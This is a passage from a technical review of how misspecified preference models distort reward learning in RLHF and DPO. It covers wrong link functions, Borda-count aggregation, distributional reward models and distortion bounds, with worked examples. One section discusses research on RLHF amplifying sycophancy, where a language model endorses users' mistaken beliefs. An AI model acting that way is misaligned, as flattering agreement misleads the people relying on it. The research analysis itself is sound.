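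A judge watches one trial of each policy and prefers whichever scored higher. The 0.7 policy beats the steady one whenever it succeeds, which is 70% of the time. It also beats the 0.3 policy about 70% of the time, if ties break at random. The steady policy beats the 0.3 policy 70% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model therefore ranks the 0.7 policy first and the steady one second, even with infinite data. The steady policy loses by 0.1 or 0.2 and wins by at least 0.8, but the comparisons don't record these margins.

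Badithela and colleagues also tried a variant of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for differences between tasks, using confidence intervals that should have limited the chance of a wrong ranking to 5%. With 1,000 comparisons, this method produced a definite but wrong ranking in five of six runs and no definite ranking in the sixth.

This is an order error only if people value the average score. Someone who will see a single trial, and cares only about which policy does better in it, is right to bet on the 0.7 policy. The judge's choices are reasonable too. The mistake is to treat choices between single outcomes as choices between policies. In robotics, a simple alternative is to average the scores, and Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons are more useful for chatbots, whose quality is hard to score directly. The example also applies to rankings of whole chatbots, because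 chatbots give different answers on different occasions. It is less relevant to a reward model that scores one fixed text at a time.

### When the system cannot express the true reward

The inferred values can be in the wrong order even when the link function is correct, if the class of reward functions is too small. This is a particular danger in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

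The usual procedure has two stages. The developer fits a reward model, then looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward after subtracting a penalty, λ times the divergence from the reference policy. If the system could adopt any behaviour at all, the best behaviour would multiply the probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ). Working backwards, one can calculate the reward that any given behaviour implies, up to a constant for each prompt:

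implied reward of a response = λ log( its probability under the trained model / its probability under the reference policy )

DPO puts these implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the language model to minimize that loss. This is equivalent to the two-stage procedure if the model can produce every possible distribution of responses. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response, so it can express only some reward functions.

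Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what happens when the true reward is not among them. With unlimited data, DPO finds the expressible reward function r that minimizes

sum over pairs of n(pair) × KL( true choice probabilities ‖ choice probabilities under r )

where n(pair) is the number of times annotators compared the pair, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one set of probabilities predicts another. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the model can express. The point where it lands depends on n, so the learned values depend on which pairs the developer happened to collect.

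The example has three responses, X, Y and Z, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter, θ, and produces the responses with probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0 and produces all three equally often. Up to a constant, the implied rewards are α, −α and 0, where α = λθ. The model can therefore raise the implied reward of X only by lowering that of Y by the same amount.

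Suppose almost all the comparisons are between X and Z. People prefer X, whose true reward is 1 higher, so DPO sets α close to 1 to match their choices. This gives Y, the best response, an implied reward of −1. Y now ranks last, 2 below X, although its true reward is 1 higher than X's. With λ = 1, the trained model produces X 67% of the time and Y 9% of the time. Training on accurate preferences has therefore lowered the average true reward from 2 to 1.85, while two-stage training with an accurate reward model would have raised it.

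If most of the comparisons are between X and Y instead, α becomes negative and Y ranks first. When the other two pairs appear equally often, the X–Z pair has to appear about 3.6 times as often as each of them before the model favours X. Even when Y ranks first, the order is wrong, because Z ranks above X. No value of α gives the true order of Y, X, Z, so the choice of pairs determines which mistake the model makes.

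Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each response during training, so that the sum can match the true reward even when the language model alone cannot. Without restrictions, these numbers could fit the comparisons by themselves and the model would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only adjustments that would not change the policy that two-stage training produces, as long as that policy stays close to the reference policy.

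In the example, this restriction means that X and Y must receive the same adjustment. The true rewards then split up in only one way, apart from an irrelevant constant:

(2, 3, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1)

The first part is an implied reward that the model can express, with α = −0.5, and the second part is the adjustment. Their sum matches the true rewards exactly, so it fits every pair, and α no longer depends on how often each pair appears. The model moves towards Y.

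For real language models, AuxDPO adds two adjustable numbers per comparison and uses a penalty to enforce the restriction approximately. Gopalan and colleagues tested it on three models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, using exam questions from MMLU-Pro and pairs of responses from RewardBench 2. They trained the models either on part of the same benchmark or on a separate collection of preferences, and measured how often each model scored the better response higher. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. In one of them, DPO reduced accuracy by 8% relative to the untrained model, whereas AuxDPO raised it by 18%. The largest model was also tested on answering the exam questions itself. Training on the separate preferences raised its accuracy from 25% to 27% with DPO and to 39% with AuxDPO.

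The theory predicts gains of this kind, but other explanations are possible. The researchers did not count how often DPO reversed an order, and the additional adjustable numbers might help training for other reasons. They compared AuxDPO only with DPO and two related methods, so the benchmark results don't show whether it matches two-stage training in practice. Two-stage training can also go wrong if the reward class is too small, but a developer can make the reward model larger without changing the system it trains.

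### A reward gap with the wrong sign

A wrong preference model can also reverse the average ranking of two types of response. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study the tendency of language models to endorse a user's mistaken belief. They measure annotators' bias as the log-odds of choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one, averaged over all such pairs. This average equals the difference between the mean fitted rewards of the two types if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, but the two numbers can have opposite signs if it is wrong.

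In their counterexample, the system produces two agreeing responses, K and L, 10% and 50% of the time, and two correcting responses, M and N, 30% and 10% of the time. The annotators choose as follows.

| | Over M | Over N |
|---|---|---|
| K | 41.4% | 12.6% |
| L | 35.6% | 98.0% |

They also choose K over L 49.1% of the time and M over N 5.6% of the time. The average log-odds are +0.316, a bias towards agreement, but the fitted rewards average 0.066 lower for the agreeing responses than for the correcting ones.

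This counterexample is weaker evidence than it first appears. The annotators prefer M to L, L to N, and N to M, each by a clear majority. If people usually pick the better of two options, no single set of values can produce this cycle, so the counterexample does not apply when everyone shares the same values. It is also debatable which sign is wrong. The positive average comes from one lopsided pair, L against N. When responses are weighted by how often the system produces them, the agreeing responses win only 48% of their comparisons with correcting ones, and on that measure the fitted reward has the right sign.

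Shapira and colleagues also prove a bound that shows when the sign is safe. Let ε be the average error in the model's predicted probabilities for pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, and suppose all the true and predicted probabilities for these pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

fitted reward gap ≥ average log-odds − ε / ( δ (1 − δ) )

With probabilities between 10% and 90%, an average log-odds of 0.316 guarantees a positive gap as long as the average error is below 2.8 percentage points. With probabilities as extreme as 98%, the error has to be below 0.6 points. As in the four-option example, a wrong model is most dangerous when people are nearly unanimous. In tests of three public reward models, agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. But annotators who really prefer agreement would also produce this result, so it doesn't measure the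 harm from a wrong model.

### What people compare when they compare behaviour over time

The link function converts a difference into a probability, but the analyst must also decide which quantities to subtract. For single responses, these are the responses' values. For short clips of behaviour, called segments, the choice is less obvious. Most work follows Christiano and colleagues in assuming that people compare the sum of the rewards within each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people are more likely to compare how close each segment comes to the best possible course of action.

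Their simplest example is a task in which every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. One segment shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will be indifferent, although most people would surely prefer the first. In another example, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other segment, the car avoids the crash but scrapes the wall. The first has the higher summed reward because the crash hasn't happened yet. If people choose the second, an analyst who assumes that they compare summed rewards must conclude that they value scraping a wall above driving undamaged, which is an order error.

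Knox and colleagues propose a model based on regret. Let V be the highest total reward that anyone could expect from a given situation onwards. If actions have predictable consequences, then

regret of a segment = V(start) − ( sum of rewards in the segment + V(end) )

The probability of choosing one segment over another is the logistic function of the difference in regret, with lower regret preferred. Regret is zero if every action was the best available, and positive otherwise. The definition leaves out luck, so buying a losing lottery ticket has the same regret as buying a winning one. The two models make the same predictions if both segments start in the same situation and run to the end of the task without chance events.

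Knox and colleagues collected choices from people who watched a vehicle move around a grid. A model based on regret predicted these choices better than one based on summed reward, and the rewards learned with it led to better behaviour. The researchers also proved that unlimited choices based on regret are always enough to identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one, whereas choices based on summed reward may not be. However, the regret model assumes that people can recognise the best course of action, which is less plausible in fields where they have little expertise.

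*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) asks what an analyst learns by assuming summed reward when people actually choose by regret. The answer follows from the formulas. The advantage of an action is its reward plus V of the next situation, minus V of the present one. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other. The regret of a segment is minus the sum of its advantages, so the regret model says

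P(segment 1 over segment 2) = logistic( sum of advantages in 1 − sum of advantages in 2 )

This is the standard model with advantages in place of rewards. An analyst who fits the standard model therefore learns the advantages and mistakes them for rewards.

Reward and advantage can rank actions differently. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and collecting a coin one step off the route to the goal adds 1. The step that collects the coin then has a reward of 0, higher than the −1 for a step along the route. But stepping off the route and back adds two steps, and the coin makes up for only one of them. The coin step therefore has an advantage of −1, lower than the route step's advantage of 0.

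This order error does no harm in the original environment if the fit is exact, because turning rewards into advantages is a case of the behaviour-preserving transformation that Rawat and Rust describe, with V as the function h. It does harm when the environment changes. If someone moves the goal to the far side of the coin, the shortest route passes over the coin, but the learned function still penalises that step and gives its highest score to steps towards the old goal. The analyst has learned how to act in one environment and will mistake this for what people value in every environment.

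The dispute has made little difference for most language models so far, because an annotator usually judges one complete response. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) expect it to matter more as developers train language models on tasks that require many sequential decisions.

### Getting people to choose as the model assumes

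Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest that a developer can respond to misspecification by trying to get people to choose in the way the model assumes, rather than looking for a model that fits their choices. The aim is to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves.

They tested this idea in a game where a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50. Each step subtracts 1 or 2 points depending on the road surface, a coin adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1. The researchers first taught the participants these rewards. Participants then compared pairs of short segments, mostly three moves long, and the researchers fitted reward functions to their choices. They judged each fitted reward function by whether a system that optimised it would play nearly perfectly.

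The first experiment displayed each segment's summed reward or regret next to it. A real developer could not do this, since it requires knowing the true rewards. The second taught people to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it. The third gave the same lessons but then collected choices in a different game, with a spaceship and new rewards. The fourth changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some participants read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage them to compare summed rewards, and others read "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage them to think about regret. The last repeated this in a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places. The researchers also tried to steer people there towards a third quantity, the change in expected reward, which resembles regret but counts good and bad luck.

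| Intervention | Quantity people should compare | People (intervention / control) | Choices fit the intended model better? | Learned rewards better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | No |
| Teaching | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching, then a new game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
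| Teaching, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Changing the question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Changing the question, with random tunnels | Change in expected reward | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Changing the question, with random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

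Teaching people to compare summed rewards made their choices fit the summed-reward model but made the learned rewards worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty in identifying rewards. When two segments have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change which has the higher sum, but it can completely change the best behaviour. If the vehicle gains a point at each step instead of losing one, it does best by driving around forever. Only comparisons in which one segment ends early can rule this out, and these made up 72 of the 500 pairs.

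Regret was harder to teach. After learning to calculate it and then learning a new game, participants reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned about summed reward, and their choices were no closer to the regret model than the control group's. They also had less room to improve, because the control group's choices in the new game already fitted the regret model better than the choices of participants trained on summed reward fitted the summed-reward model. This supports Knox and colleagues' view of how people naturally choose.

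The evidence for the more practical interventions is weak. Each group in the analysis had nine or ten people, and the significance tests treated their several hundred choices as separate observations, although choices by the same person are likely to be related. The researchers also excluded many participants who seemed not to understand the game or pay attention. In the teaching experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people in each of the control and summed-reward groups but only 1 of 11 in the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than what they had learned. In the experiment that changed the question, they excluded 33 of 60. Wording can also have unintended effects. With the random tunnels, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" should have directed people to the change in expected reward, but the only significant shift was towards regret.

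These interventions affect which quantity people compare but don't address how reliably they compare it. The fitted reward functions still relied on a logistic curve. If people's errors follow another curve, or if some segments are harder to judge than others, the fitted values can be in the wrong order even when everyone compares the quantity that the developer intended.

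## One reward function fitted to people who disagree

Most reward models give a response the same score whoever is judging it. When a developer fits such a model to the choices of many people, the model treats every difference between their values as noise. This is equivalent to a parametric prior over people with zero variance, so the model cannot learn that their values differ, however much data it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind the method, raises the question of what the reward should represent when people differ: their average values, those of a subgroup, each person's own, or some robust compromise. A developer who follows the standard procedure never makes this choice, but the fitted reward still combines people's values in a particular way.

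### Why the pooled model is wrong

The pooled model is misspecified even if each person follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, because an average of different logistic curves is not a logistic curve. Suppose half the annotators value responses X, Y and Z at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. The first group chooses X over Y 88% of the time and the second does so 50% of the time, so X wins 69% of comparisons. Y beats Z equally often. A Bradley-Terry model that matches both shares predicts that X beats Z 83% of the time, but the true share is 74%. The indifferent annotators keep the true share below 75% however large the first group's gap in value between X and Z becomes, whereas a logistic curve keeps rising towards 100%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that some mixtures of Bradley-Terry models fit no single Bradley-Terry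 model.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition for a fit. There must be a positive number h for each response such that, for every pair that annotators compare,

(how often A beats B) / (how often B beats A) = h(A) / h(B)

Data meet this condition if the winner and the loser of each comparison come independently from two fixed sources. A developer can arrange this by taking "good" responses from one generator and "bad" ones from another, but the reward then describes the difference between the generators, which may not match what people value. If the condition fails, the fit is the same kind of projection that Gopalan and colleagues found for DPO, so it depends on how often each pair appears. With a mixed population, the fit depends on these frequencies even if the reward model can give every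 response its own score.

In the example, everyone ranks X, Y and Z in the same order, so pooling mainly causes the shrinkage that usually results from unobserved differences. Pooling does more harm when people want opposite things.

### The Borda count theorem

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model. It may be the identity of the annotator, the criterion they were applying or a momentary error. They prove that pooled Bradley-Terry learning ranks options by a rule that the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections:

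Borda count of A = average, over the options B, of the probability that a random person chooses A over B

One option gets a higher fitted reward than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. The theorem assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any pair, and an unrestricted score for each option. The fitting procedure also includes a small penalty on large scores, so that a best fit always exists.

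Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. It rests on the match between predicted and actual wins that ordered the four options correctly once annotators compared every pair. Without the penalty, the best fit satisfies

Borda count of A = average, over the options B, of logistic( r(A) − r(B) )

The right-hand side rises with r(A) and is otherwise the same for every option, so an option with a higher Borda count always has a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo already had this equation, but he assumed that the results followed a Bradley-Terry model. The proof holds without that assumption, even if people share no values.

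The proof also allows some options to appear more often than others, provided that both options in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution. The Borda count then gives more weight to opponents that appear more often. The theorem does not cover data in which some options are compared only with certain others, as in the earlier example where annotators compared three of the six possible pairs. It also does not cover restricted reward functions. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Luise Ge and colleagues that a reward function linear in fixed features can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

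If people choose without error, an option's Borda count is its average percentile across their individual rankings. How strongly each person prefers the option to the ones below it therefore makes little difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. The others benefit greatly from the information. Mentioning the grants has the higher average value, but the fitted reward is higher for leaving them out.

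The Borda order matches the order of average values if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option, apart from some unusual distributions. The two orders can differ even if the majority prefers the option with the higher average value in every pair. The technical answer that annotators found hard to assess had this majority support but still had fewer total wins than the plain answer.

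*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that the pooled fit gives people with strong preferences the least influence per unit of preference. The result assumes rewards linear in known features and normally distributed feature differences, the conditions under which a wrong curve would otherwise change only the scale. The pooled weights are then proportional to an average of people's own weights, in which each person counts in proportion to their average value of p(1 − p), where p is their probability of choosing one response over the other. This value is 0.25 for a pair on which someone is undecided and about 0.01 for a pair on which they choose the same response 99% of the time.

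### A mild majority and a strong minority

A small example shows how far the fitted reward can depart from the average.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of people | 3 | 0 |
| 45% of people | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 1.65 | 4.5 |

The majority choose A 95.3% of the time and the minority almost never do, so A wins 0.55 × 0.953, or 52.4%, of all comparisons. The pooled model converts this share into a reward difference of log(0.524/0.476), or 0.10, in favour of A. But B's average value is nearly three times A's, so a single person with those average values would choose A only 5% of the time.

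The strength of the minority's preference hardly affects the data. If they valued B at 3 instead of 10, A would win 54.5% of comparisons and would also have the higher average value. If they valued B at 1,000, A would still win 52.4%. The loss in average value can therefore grow without limit while the fitted reward barely changes.

Suppose there is a third option, C, which the majority value at 2 and the minority at 8. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, C wins 56.8% of its comparisons, B wins 46.9% and A wins 46.3%. C comes first and also has the highest average value, 4.7. But adding C has moved B ahead of A, although nobody has changed their mind about either. A loses to C more often than B does, and the Borda count now includes those comparisons.

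The learned ranking depends on how often an option appears in the data as well as on whether it appears. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups value three responses differently. The first group values A, B and C at 6, 1 and 4, and the second values them at 3, 9 and 4. Raising C's share of the data from 2% to 4% is enough to move A above B in the learned ranking, even with infinite data.

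### Learning a spread of values

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning as a way to detect such disagreement. The reward model predicts a spread of values for each response instead of a single score. In one version, the spread is a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and a comparison that A wins over B adds this to the loss:

−log Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √( s(A)² + s(B)² ) )

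This is Thurstone's model with a separate spread for each response. In the other version, the model assigns probabilities to a grid of evenly spaced values. The spread represents hidden context rather than a shortage of data, so it does not necessarily shrink with more data. To measure the effect of hidden context on a whole data set, the researchers calculate r², the share of the total variation in value that comes from differences between the responses' means.

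They first tested the method on options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 is worth its own number to everyone. Each option from 0.8 up is worth twice its number to half the people and nothing to the rest, so its average value is still its number. An ordinary reward model closely followed the Borda count, as the theorem predicts. The Borda count ranks an option worth 0.9 on average the same as one worth 0.4. The new method correctly assigned a wide spread of values to the options above 0.8.

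The second test used HH-RLHF, a data set in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. A model trained on both halves gets no input showing which criterion applied. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one when the prompt was a jailbreak, which is designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They also measured how often each model agreed with annotators about helpfulness on ordinary prompts. For the models that predict a spread, they scored responses in two ways, by the mean and by the 1st percentile of the spread.

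| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful response | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal curve, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal curve, bottom 1% | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Grid, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Grid, bottom 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

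The method detected the mixture. With normal curves, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for the two combined. The grid version gave lower figures but showed the same pattern.

The improvement on jailbreaks came from the cautious scoring rule. When responses were scored by the mean instead, both new models scored harmful responses higher more often than the ordinary model did. Caution helped because a harmful answer does well on one criterion and terribly on the other. Caution wouldn't settle a disagreement in which each option is terrible for someone, as in the choice between A and B. The loss also treats the values of two responses as independent draws, so the model can represent that opinions of A and B both vary widely, but not that the people who like A are the ones who dislike B.

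### What unlabelled comparisons can reveal

The zero point of each person's value scale is arbitrary, so moving it should not change a ranking that combines people's values. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a rule that combines people's values for each response separately meets this requirement only if it is a weighted sum, apart from a constant. This rules out ranking responses by their value to the worst-off person or by the product of everyone's values. The proof does not cover the Borda count, because a response's score there also depends on the values of other responses. Shirali and colleagues regard the equally weighted average as the natural choice.

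Nobody can learn the order of average values from comparisons without knowing which choices came from the same person or type of person. In the 55/45 population, A wins 52.4% of comparisons even though B has the higher average value. A would win the same share if everyone valued A at 0.10 more than B, but then A would have the higher average. The two populations produce the same data, so any method must give the wrong order for one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this general result for people who choose without error, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous link function.

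One way around the impossibility is to assume that people's values are distributed symmetrically around the average. Aouad and colleagues show that the majority in each pair then prefers the option with the higher average value. Their sign estimator therefore looks for the reward function that agrees with as many individual choices as possible, ignoring the size of the reward differences. They tested it on simulated people calibrated to real users, without imposing symmetry. It ranked 8% of pairs in the opposite order to their average values, compared with 12% for the standard fit. The angle between the estimated and true average weights fell from 63 to 41 degrees, which is still a large error. The estimator also fails in the 55/45 population, where the majority prefers the option with the lower average value.

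Another way is to get more than one choice from each person. Suppose everyone compares A with B twice, and their errors are independent. Then 50% of people choose A both times in the 55/45 population, but only 27% do in the population where everyone slightly prefers A. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proves that the number of repetitions needed to rank options by average value grows with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in average value between any two options. Good methods achieve this rate, while averaging the usual estimates for each person can require a number proportional to 1/gap². The public chatbot ranking LM Arena had fewer than three votes per user in its January 2024 data, and these rarely repeated a question.

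Shirali and colleagues show that DPO can benefit from knowing only that two choices came from the same annotator. A model of such paired choices reveals how much people's reward differences vary, which allows an approximate correction to the loss. With richer data, an exact solution is possible. If one person of each type judges every pair, and the types are equally common, the developer can keep only the unanimous judgements. For two types with reward differences d₁ and d₂ between A and B,

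P(both choose A) / P(both choose B) = exp(d₁ + d₂)

The log-odds among unanimous pairs therefore give the sum of the differences, which is twice the average. If the two groups in the A and B example were equally large, the sum would be 3 − 10 = −7, so unanimous choices would favour B by about 1,100 to 1. But fewer than 5% of judgements would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly and reaches the right answer must discard every disagreement, if the loss depends on the responses only through the model's probabilities for them.

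They tried the unanimity method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three simulated types of user: one preferred long text, one short and one medium-length. Agreement with the average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. They built the data by resampling each comparison until all three simulated users agreed, which would be expensive with real people. A developer who knows each person's type can avoid discarding data by fitting a separate reward for each type and averaging them.

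### How much average value pooling can lose

Since the average is out of reach in general, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the result can be. They define the distortion of a training method as the largest possible value, over all populations, of the ratio

(average value of the best permitted policy) / (average value of the trained policy)

where a permitted policy is one that stays within a set distance of the reference policy. A distortion of 2 means that the method may lose half of the average value it could have achieved.

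The analysis assumes that everyone's values lie between 0 and 1 and that their choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with the same rationality constant β. It also assumes an unlimited number of people, with only a few comparisons from each. It considers a single prompt, so generalisation plays no part, and the policy may take any form. For large β, the bounds are roughly as follows.

| Method | No limit on distance from the reference policy | With a limit |
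|---|---|---|
| Reward-model training and DPO | Between β and β²/4 | At least exponential in β |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | β/2 | β/2 |

Some loss is unavoidable, as an example with β = 4.6 shows. At this β, a person picks the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time. Suppose 19% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while 81% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50:50, so the data don't show which response is special. The special response has an average value of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. With many responses, any method will almost certainly miss the special one and lose more than half the achievable value. The exact bound for this β is 2.34.

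Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced, attains that bound without giving each response a single score. The developer models the probability that people prefer one response to another, then looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted policy. Such a policy always exists, though it may have to randomise. When majority preferences form a cycle, which no single set of scores can reproduce, a policy that mixes the responses in the cycle can win at least half the time against each of them.

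The guarantee follows from a bound on the logistic curve. For values u(x) and u(y) between 0 and 1,

P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ β ( u(x)/4 − k u(y) ), where k = ( logistic(β) − 1/2 ) / β

Here 1/4 is the slope of the curve for a very weak preference, and k is its average slope up to the strongest possible one. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average value, so averaging the inequality over people and responses shows that the best average value is at most 1/(4k), or approximately β/2, times the Nash policy's. This factor, the distortion, is how much a weak preference shifts the choice share per unit of strength, divided by the same figure for the strongest preference.

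Reward-model training loses more average value when the developer limits how far the policy can move and the training comparisons cover different responses from those the policy can produce. A version of Gölz and colleagues' construction with β = 10 has three responses, D, E and F. Nearly everyone values them at 0.1, 0 and 1 respectively, but two people in 10,000 value E at 1 and both D and F at 0. F beats both D and E almost every time, but E does slightly better against F than D does because its few supporters reliably choose it. If F appears 25,000 times as often as D or E in the training comparisons, this advantage gives E a higher fitted reward than D. A system that can hardly ever produce F must then mostly produce D or E, and optimising the reward leads it to E, whose average value is 500 times lower than D's.

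The example is extreme, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy. But they prove that no function of β bounds the distortion of reward-model training when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

Nash learning does not recover the strength of people's preferences either. With only two options, it follows the majority, so it also chooses A in the 55/45 population and obtains 1.65 instead of 4.5. Dividing all the values by 10 brings them into the required range with β = 10, for which the bound on the ratio of 4.5 to 1.65 is 5, and the actual ratio is 2.7.

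Typical losses may be much smaller than these. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured distortion on held-out ratings. The average distortion for the worst-affected group was 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with a method that could serve different coffees to different groups. But four coffees are an easy test, and distortion depends on the zero point of the ratings, because adding the same amount to every rating brings the ratio closer to 1.

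### The case for pooling

All these losses assume that average value is the right target. Halpern and colleagues explain that someone might prefer the Borda count because it rewards broadly acceptable options and tends to rank polarising ones lower. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users value long, medium and short summaries at 4, 1 and 0, another third at 0, 1 and 4, and the rest at 0, 1 and 0. Medium summaries narrowly have the highest Borda count, although their average value is 1 and the others' is 1.33. Shirali and colleagues call this the promotion of mediocrity. But a medium summary gives every user something, whereas a long or short one gives two thirds of users nothing, so a developer could reasonably choose the medium one.

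Averaging also requires comparing how strongly different people hold their preferences, and their choices provide no direct evidence for this. B's average of 4.5 is correct only if the minority's 10 is in the same units as the majority's 3. If the minority were four times as consistent in their judgements, a true value of 2.5 would produce the same choices. B's average would then be 1.13, and A's higher reward would be correct. Even when values are comparable, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

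Aouad and colleagues defend the average with a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. If individuals and society all satisfy the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's values must be a weighted sum of individual values. The theorem does not determine how to measure those values on a common scale or what the weights should be. Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of aggregate is a social and political question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

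The argument from broad acceptability is also limited, because the Borda count measures how many options people prefer to a response but captures very little about how much they dislike it. In the original 55/45 example, A comes first even though 45% of people strongly oppose it, and the compromise wins only once C is available.

Anyone who defends the Borda count therefore also has to defend the set of responses that annotators compare. Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, inferring each group's values from its answers. For 306 questions, changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the top answer. For half of those 306 questions, shifting 23% of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking. One question asked how likely people were to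 consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When all answers were sampled equally, the Borda count's top answer was only the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, and a modest change in the sampling put a different answer first.

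## Fixed priors and fixed rationality constants when data are scarce

Most of the errors described so far would remain even if annotators compared every pair of responses a million times. Real data sets are far smaller, and when annotators have compared a response only a few times, its inferred value also depends on the prior (in this section, a prior in the strict Bayesian sense). The rationality constant β affects how far a few choices can move the estimate away from that prior.

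### A penalty on large rewards is a prior

A common prior for a Bradley-Terry model gives each option's value an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability of the recorded choices:

P(r given the choices) ∝ [ product over comparisons of logistic( r(preferred) − r(rejected) ) ] × [ product over options of exp( −r(option)² / 2τ² ) ]

The peak of this posterior is the most probable set of values. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign shows that the peak minimises

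−( sum over comparisons of log logistic( r(preferred) − r(rejected) ) ) + (1/2τ²) × ( sum over options of r(option)² )

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, summed instead of averaged. The second penalises large values. Engineers call this L2 regularisation and often add it just to prevent overfitting. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that the penalised estimate equals the posterior peak. A developer who adds the penalty has therefore adopted a normal prior, whether or not it reflects any belief about people. In a neural network, the penalty usually applies to the weights, and the prior it implies for rewards is harder to work out.

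Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, evaluated priors for rating sports teams against four requirements. For example, the prior should treat all teams alike, and removing one team should not change the prior for the others. Two families meet all four requirements, the normal and a generalised logistic distribution. Each has one adjustable number that controls its width, which the requirements do not fix. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) uses the normal prior for students' abilities but also gives its variance a prior, so the data help determine the width. Hierarchical models go further and learn the prior from other people's choices.

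### How data outweigh a prior

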